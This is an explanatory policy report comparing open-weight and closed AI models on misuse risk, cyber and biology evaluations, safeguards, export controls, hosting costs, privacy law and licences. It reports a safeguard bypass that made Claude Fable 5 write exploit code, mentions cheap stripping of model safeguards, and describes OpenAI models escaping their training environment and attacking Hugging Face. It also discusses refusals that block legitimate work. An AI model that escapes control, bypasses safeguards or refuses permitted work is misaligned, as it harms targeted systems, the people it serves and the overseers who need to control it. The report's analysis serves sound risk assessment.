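marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by how much misuse they add beyond what existing tools already allow. If 20 of every 100 attempted break-ins succeed with existing tools and 23 would succeed with a new model, the model's marginal contribution is three break-ins per hundred attempts, although it may have helped with all 23.

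OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most of the company's biology evaluations, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. This is a good argument for releasing one model, but it weakens as more developers use it. If five developers in turn each compare their model only with the previous one, and each model adds three successful break-ins per hundred attempts, a rate of 20 per hundred rises to 35, even though no single increase looks serious.

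The answer also depends on whether what people "can already do" includes using closed models. CAISI's results on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, show why this matters. The closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, were switched off for the test. The Kimi K3 score comes from a later CAISI assessment.

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
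|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selected | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone who downloads it | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloads it | 21.4% |

Kimi K3 scored about 11 points higher than GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, but no higher than GPT-5.5, which is closed. Its release therefore added nothing for criminals who could get GPT-5.5 to help them. If GPT-5.5's safeguards worked perfectly, the release would have added the full 11 points, so an open release adds more when the safeguards on closed models are better.

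### AISI's hacking tests

AISI measured how long defenders have before open-weight models give everyone the abilities of the best closed models. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and compared them with earlier closed models. AISI considered each a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model at the time of its release.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. AISI used these 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with older ones. It also gave the closed comparison models the full set with 50 million tokens per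 task, and this did not change which models it chose for comparison.

The second part used simulated company networks that a model had to attack without human help. AISI gives the most detail about one called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model generally made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

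| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network. That lag must have been more than seven months, because DeepSeek did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

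GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on the network until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. This matters for forecasting because, if the problem was the long plan, a model that is better at long tasks in general could get further without any extra training in hacking.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

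| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek failed by chance, but not if it stalled at the same step every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

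The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. At a well-run company, a model would face both defences, and setting off an alarm would have consequences, so the number of steps completed probably overstates what these models could do there. The overstatement may be smaller for the many hospitals that are less well defended.

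However, AISI thinks that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' best performance, because it did little to tune them or the software around them. A determined group could spend months on such improvements. AISI also based its claim of a narrower gap on only two models from 2026, and it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

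CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

### GLM-5.3

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. It compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October, using a version of Epoch's general index restricted to security. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, built this scale from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct attacks.

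The estimate looks longer than AISI's, but the two cover different models and tests. It also leaves unclear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 as its first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, before Mythos, while counting from the October publication gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos appeared. Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3's abilities as similarly strong, which isn't quite the same as equal.

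The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, using 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a single success is a lenient measure of a model's reliability, but it is reasonable for judging the threat from an attacker who can keep trying.

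Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published at the end of October, reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. In an offline copy of the real environment, a user could have lost files from their computer just by visiting a web page. The fastest successful attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

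The $1,000 excludes most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, so the six successful attacks account for only about 6% of the spending. An attacker would have to pay for some of the same preparation, though perhaps only once. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never succeeded, but they consider this failure weak evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or better instructions.

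No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. This is more worrying than a failure of safeguards on downloaded weights, because the companies hosting these copies could have monitored the work. The researchers told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a previously unknown flaw used in the later attacks, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release.

The experiment is good evidence that someone with modest funds can now get help that once required rare skills or special access to a closed model, but it doesn't measure harm. Both browsers had already moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

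### Biology

The evidence on biological misuse is older and less direct, because nobody can test a biological attack as safely as an attack on an offline browser. To find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of experts, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

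Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. The altered gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a demanding test because few attackers could match OpenAI's staff and equipment. OpenAI was judging its own product, although an internal safety group reviewed the work. The main weakness is that the result dates from August 2025 and the weights will remain available, so someone could later combine them with better training methods or search tools than OpenAI had.

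Another way to reduce the risk is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had resisted.

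Filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards that can work after a model is released. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents. The experiment also used small models, so it can't show whether a larger one could work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking, because the texts that teach people to find and repair software flaws also teach attackers.

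A vaccine laboratory might need some of the knowledge that a filter removes from a model. It could restore part of that knowledge by supplying its own documents through retrieval, without making it available to everyone who downloads the model.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure even if it helped nobody. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals intact, so its results are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could get.

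### Misuse and accidents with closed models

Closed models can help criminals too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers broke into a few of them, and Claude did most of the work with little human direction. Claude's safeguards did not stop the campaign at the outset.

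Anthropic could, however, investigate the activity, ban the accounts and warn the targets, because the model ran on its servers. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have had a record of the attack. Misuse of closed models is therefore more likely to come to light, so a higher number of known incidents doesn't mean that closed models are more dangerous.

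A closed model can also cause harm without an outside attacker. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* describes how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in 2026, hacked OpenAI's internal systems and eventually attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, and everyone involved took weeks to work out what had happened.

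Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* also presents the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week while a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, because the defender was a company with many AI engineers. A hospital with two network staff could download the same model but have no one with time to use it.

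### Refusals that stop legitimate work

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. According to longform.social, Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests involving offensive hacking, advanced biological research, chemistry-related risks and attempts to copy its models. A radiology department would rarely ask about any of these, but a vaccine laboratory or a firm that tests hospital networks might ask about one of them every day.

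The specialist may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. ForkLog reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5 passes distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Rerouting is less disruptive than a refusal, but the specialist loses the greater ability that was the reason for renting a closed model. Published benchmark scores may come from a version with fewer safeguards, so a laboratory comparing models should test them with the kind of request it will send.

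To measure the full hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions with system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have interfered with the tests. Most security researchers can't get access to such versions. It is hard to say how often the ordinary versions refuse legitimate work, since a useful figure would need a large sample of real requests and an independent judgement of each person's purpose.

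Vetted access, in which a provider checks who a customer is before allowing work it would block for the public, is a partial answer. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

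These programmes leave some people out. Z.ai argues that free-software developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but a hospital's security contractor, for example, could still have trouble getting approved. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

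Vetting also works only while no equally capable model is available for download. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. AISI's measurements from the following month don't support that for the strongest closed models, but they suggest that the advantage lasts for months rather than years. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that limiting who can use a model is a reasonable defence for Claude but can't protect anyone from an open-weight model that criminals already have.

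Z.ai took this approach temporarily when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of hacking. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws the model can find, but it doesn't address flaws that appear in new software after the release.

### Nathan Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has been a prominent critic of alarm about open-weight models. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he acknowledged that Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares because the threat to computer systems was present rather than hypothetical. By early autumn he was more confident. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, and that more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more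 or less fine" if somebody had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April.

There was then a rush of serious flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim on 30 October. He largely stood by it but said that he was nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and that he should have given more credit to safety researchers who had described the danger in measured terms.

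Some of Lambert's critics had replied that nobody in the AI safety community had predicted a true disaster. He answered with quotations from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written, much more cautiously, that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert's reply is effective against Wiblin's prediction, but it doesn't show that everyone who worried about open-weight models expected a catastrophe.

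Lambert also used Epoch AI's browser test to argue that a working attack is only one part of a crime, since an attacker would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it. A laboratory success therefore doesn't show how many people would be harmed. But criminals already know how to attract people to websites, so the attack that GLM-5.3 built may have been the hardest part for them to obtain.

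The events of October don't settle the argument. Both defenders and attackers find flaws, so a rise in published flaws could mean that repairs are speeding up. When attackers break in, investigators may be unable to tell whether they used an open-weight model, a closed one or none at all. Lambert relies mostly on the absence of visible disaster over one or two months, which counts against the most alarming forecasts but would do little to reveal a slow increase in ordinary crime. A better test would compare how often attackers succeed against similar organisations before and after a release, and allow for better closed models released at the same time.

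### When somebody adapts a released model

When a radiology department fine-tunes a downloaded model on its reports, it adds almost nothing to the misuse risk created by the model's original release. Criminals can already download the original, and training it on a hospital's report format won't help anyone attack a network.

OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that the same can hold even for more dangerous subjects. The model still performed below o3 after experts trained it for the worst outcomes. The experiment covered only one model in 2025, and a stronger base model might gain more. Attackers can adapt open-weight models too, and AISI said it had probably underestimated the ones it assessed, but the original release also makes such adaptation possible.

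An adapted model can add risk if it contains something the original lacked. For example, a developer might filter dangerous biology out of a model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and a laboratory might then train it on detailed unpublished work in the same area. Publishing the new weights may undo the filtering for everyone and save an attacker the difficult part of the work. Publishing the adapter alone would have the same effect, since anyone could add it to the public base model. If the laboratory keeps the files on its own machines, outsiders gain nothing unless someone steals the files.

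The organisation also faces a smaller internal risk, because a model with weakened refusals would be running without a provider's filters and monitoring. A department can compare how often the model refuses before and after training, and limit who can use it. It could also restrict the system to turning dictated findings into reports, so that staff have no general chat window for other requests.

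## Deployment records of access, hosting, cost and rules

A department that runs its own copy of a model decides who can use it. With a closed model, the provider also influences who can use it, and in June 2026 the US government did as well.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and for one vulnerability it also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

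According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a second model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

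The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, linked it to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with the Amazon report can easily check this claim.

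The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Customers had therefore used Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for 19. They kept every older Claude model, including Opus 4.8, so a radiology department that had switched to Fable that week could have switched back. An order against a model the department had validated and used for a year would have done much more damage. The law firm Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that software bought from another company may depend on a model the customer doesn't know about.

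The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions. A laboratory that had tested the model before 12 June would have had to retest it.

### What downloaded weights would have changed

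The withdrawal of Fable on 12 June would not have affected a department running Kimi K2.7 on its own machine, but that department would have been using a weaker model than Fable before, during and after the withdrawal. Closed-model customers fell back on Opus 4.8, which was probably still better than any model they could have downloaded that month.

Downloaded weights protect against a worse order, which might last longer or cover all of a provider's models. This protection matters most outside the United States. The June order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. If providers learn to verify nationality, a similar order could cut off a hospital in Bonn but not one in Boston.

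Z.ai used this as a selling point. The day after the order, it released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promised access without borders, according to Lawfare.

Export law fits downloadable weights better than a hosted service. Rozenshtein notes that weights are the technology itself, whereas an API customer never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and getting an answer is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules, because the user sees neither the weights nor the code. The same rules exempt software that is already widely available. Tech Policy Press adds that open weights have so far escaped export limits partly because nobody can contain them after publication.

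Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A company that hosts models could be one. A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a US host could lose access much as Anthropic's customers did, although it could look for another host. A copy on the hospital's own disk would keep working, but a government could make using it illegal.

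### Memory and staff

To run a model, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

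Bahaaeldin and colleagues ran their scan test in Bonn on a machine with eight processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 640. A model with 1.1 trillion weights would fit if compressed to 4 bits per weight, leaving 90 gigabytes free, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion weights, would still be too large. The department would have to test the compressed model before relying on it.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each word. Beam, which the US company Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This makes the model faster, but all 501 billion still have to be in memory, which takes about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

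The machine also needs room for the text it is working on. For each token, Llama 3.3 70B normally stores two sets of 128 two-byte numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers:

2 × 128 × 2 × 8 × 80 = 327,680 bytes per token

If ten radiologists each have 8,000 tokens in progress, those tokens take up about 26 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up another 35 gigabytes, so everything fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. With twenty radiologists, the total is 87 gigabytes, which does not fit, so some radiologists have to wait.

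Somebody also has to install the machine's security updates, control who can log in, watch for failures at night and arrange a fallback for when a processor breaks. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* warns that if the serving software doesn't match the model, the model's requests to use a tool can come out as ordinary text, with no error message. If the department needs content filters, it also has to replace the ones the closed provider supplied.

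In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of infrastructure as a problem with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. This finding is more believable because Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but few of the developers are likely to work in hospitals.

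### Renting by the token or by the hour

Whether a department saves money by running its own model depends mainly on how busy the machine is. The break-even point is the volume at which renting by the token costs as much as the machine:

break-even reports per day = daily cost of the machine / price per report

Suppose each radiology report takes 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. Vercel lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which comes to 2 cents a report. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model on a third-party host, costs $0.08 and $0.18 per million, or about 0.02 cents a report.

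If the department's own model has 27 billion weights and runs on one 80-gigabyte processor rented at $2.50 an hour, the processor costs $60 a day. A quarter of an engineer's time, at an assumed $160,000 a year, adds $110 a day.

| Arrangement | 1,000 reports a day | 50,000 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, by the token | $20 | $1,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, by the token | $0.21 | $10.50 |
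| Own model, processor only | $60 | $60 |
| Own model, with a quarter of an engineer | $170 | $170 |

The department's own model breaks even with Claude at 3,000 reports a day, or at 8,500 if the cost of the engineer is included. A single department would rarely write that many, though a large hospital group might.

The processor alone would cost less than renting DeepSeek only above about 286,000 reports a day, which is more than it could handle. Vercel quotes a speed of 12,553 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights. If speed falls in proportion to size, a model with 27 billion weights would run at about 3,700 tokens per second, enough for roughly 160,000 reports a day. On these assumptions, the department would never save money by running its own model instead of renting an open-weight one.

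Vercel estimates that self-hosting breaks even at two to five million tokens a day against closed models and above 50 million against hosted open-weight ones. The first range is close to the 6 million tokens in 3,000 reports. The second figure looks far too low for a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Flash, since 50 million tokens would cost only about $5 a day, much less than the processor. Vercel sells access to hosted models, but in this case its estimate makes self-hosting look more competitive than its own prices do.

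A local machine can be easier to justify for a single large job. Searching two million old reports for missed follow-up scans would cost $40,000 with Claude and $420 with DeepSeek. On the department's own processor, it would take about 12 days and cost $750, plus the time to set it up. The extra $330 over DeepSeek is small if the hospital doesn't want the reports to leave the building.

These calculations leave out accuracy, and a cheap model doesn't save money if it misses nodules. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI changed the prices of its GPT-5.6 family twice within a month, and Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August. A hospital that buys a machine knows its hardware costs for several years, but pays the same even if nobody uses the machine.

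### What customers choose

Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many model providers. Open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July. They accounted for only 8.6% of spending in July, while Anthropic received 65.1% of spending for 29.8% of the tokens. Customers apparently send large amounts of routine text to cheap models and pay more for work where mistakes are more serious.

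The gateway's customers are mostly software developers who have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Vercel's data leave out hospitals that contract directly with OpenAI or run a model on their own machines, so the figures can't show how common self-hosting is. Token counts can also exaggerate the importance of a model that writes a lot of intermediate reasoning. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise teams runs an open-weight model in production, a more modest figure than 36%.

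Three months later, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) seemed to show the opposite. It found that an open-weight model was the best buy at 3% of budgets on 31 October, down from 41% in June. These budgets were 201 possible costs per task, from 1% of GPT-5's cost to three times it, rather than customers' actual budgets. For each one, Village identified the model with the highest estimated capability at or below that cost. An open-weight model was therefore not counted if a closed model at the same price was even slightly more capable.

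The result also depends on the cost range. When Village extended it to cover 0.3% of GPT-5's cost up to ten times that cost, the open-weight share rose to 16%, because very small open-weight models win at the cheapest end. Village used the prices of hosted models and acknowledges that open-weight models can be cheaper to run on a customer's own hardware.

Vercel's and Village's findings are compatible. Vercel measured what its customers used in July, while Village calculated the best purchase for October, after OpenAI had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. In Village's own historical data, the open-weight share rose to 52% in September 2025 and fell to 26% by March, so the 3% may not last either. Both companies sell services to people who compare or switch models, and benefit from the impression that the best choice keeps changing.

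Neither company's figures tell a radiology department which is the cheapest model that formats its reports accurately enough.

### Patient data and closed models

Bahaaeldin and colleagues, clinicians and researchers at University Hospital Bonn, call it "practically near-impossible" to process protected health information with closed models, particularly in the EU. They accept that a hospital could in theory meet the rules through security certification and individual liability agreements, but they say providers don't offer such agreements at scale. They made this claim in a study of scan requests that did not survey providers' contracts.

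In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital send patient data to an outside company that signs a business associate agreement, a contract that makes the company responsible for protecting the data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer such agreements for at least some of their business services, but not for ordinary consumer chat accounts. The hospital can also remove names, dates and other identifiers before sending the data, but identifiers in free-text reports are easy to miss.

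Not every closed model comes with the zero data retention that Mozilla credits to closed services. Anthropic said in its June statement that it requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. HIPAA doesn't forbid this if the agreement covers it, but a hospital whose own policy requires zero retention could not have used Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model.

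The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't ban closed models either. It treats health data as especially sensitive, so a hospital needs a legal ground for using the data, a contract that binds the provider to the hospital's instructions, and usually a written risk assessment. Further conditions apply if the data is sent outside the EU. The large providers publish standard data-processing contracts, and several offer to process data within Europe.

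National rules can be stricter. German law requires cloud services that handle health data to have a C5 security attestation, and doctors who break patient confidentiality can be prosecuted. US authorities can also order American companies to hand over data they store in Europe, which worries some European hospitals even when the contract is sound. The statement from Bonn is therefore a believable description of how hard it is to get a closed model approved in a German hospital, but it isn't evidence that privacy law prohibits using one.

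A hospital that runs a model locally doesn't need an outside provider, but the GDPR still requires it to limit access, keep records and justify using patients' reports for training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warned that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If someone could extract patients' details from a fine-tuned adapter, the hospital would have to protect the adapter file as it protects the reports.

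### Legal duties that come with adaptation

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they made the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

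Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much the original took, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.

A radiology department will come nowhere near this. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per weight per token. Suppose the department trains a 27-billion-weight model three times over on 5,000 reports of 600 tokens each:

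6 × 27 billion × 9 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower of the two default thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²², or 23,000 times as much. Harvey's two months of training on about 150 processors might exceed that threshold, but the proper comparison would be with the original training of Kimi K3.

However, computing power is a poor measure of danger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars of computing, which would also fall far below the threshold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current rules aren't equipped for the risks of models that anyone can alter after release. The Commission's threshold supports their point, because it spares the hospital a lot of paperwork but doesn't cover the modification that regulators have most reason to worry about.

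The rules a hospital must follow depend more on what the software is for than on how much training the model had. Software that flags a lung nodule or suggests a diagnosis generally counts as a medical device in both the EU and the United States, whether the model is open-weight or closed, while software that only puts dictated findings into the hospital's standard format may not. In the EU, a device that needs an outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the AI Act, and a hospital that turns a general model into such a device can take on the duties of its provider. The Act's open-source exemptions don't remove those duties.

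EU law lets a hospital make a medical device for its own patients without the usual certification. The hospital must still meet the basic safety requirements, keep a quality system and explain why no product on the market would be suitable. It can't pass the device to a separate organisation under this exemption, so a department that gave its nodule-detecting adapter to another hospital trust would need a different legal basis.

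Somebody also has to assess each retraining of an approved device. In the United States, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the Food and Drug Administration approved a plan for such changes in advance. A department with its own copy of the weights can decide when to make a change, but one whose device depends on a closed snapshot has to make a change by the date the provider retires that snapshot.

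### Licences

Permission to download a model doesn't always include commercial use. Vercel found that most of the open-weight models its customers use carry Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow use, training and redistribution with no limit on size, but other models have licences with conditions.

| Model | Condition |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 |
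| Llama 4 | Meta's approval above a certain number of users; rules on naming and attribution |
| Devstral 2 | A commercial licence or Mistral's own service above $20 million in monthly revenue |

Any hospital with an income above $240 million a year exceeds the revenue limit, even if only one department uses the model. Llama 4's licence doesn't grant rights in its image-reading models to organisations based in the EU, so a German radiology department would have to choose another model.

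These conditions also affect whether a model qualifies for the AI Act exemption. The Commission doesn't treat a licence as open if it limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. By that standard, neither Llama 4 nor Devstral 2 qualifies.

Models in the same family can have different licences. Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms and the fourth under Apache 2.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has an Apache 2.0 licence, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a separate Qwen licence. The department should save the licence from the exact download page along with the weights. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights to the version it covers, so a developer that tightens its terms later can't withdraw the rights to an older copy.

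### The US debate over Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and US politicians debated whether Americans should use them in the second half of 2026. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) repeated an Axios report that the Trump administration was considering procurement restrictions and security warnings as alternatives to a general ban. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

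The restrictions so far apply mainly to the government itself. In October, the administration barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products and services, as Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Zhou found no general commercial ban as of mid-October, but describes two proposals that would go further than the DeepSeek order:

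- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, or models derived from them.

The second proposal matters most to people who adapt models, because it defines derived models to include those made by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. If it became law, a military hospital could not use a Qwen model that it had trained on its own reports. Harvey could not sell Tenet to the Defense Department either, because Tenet is built on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

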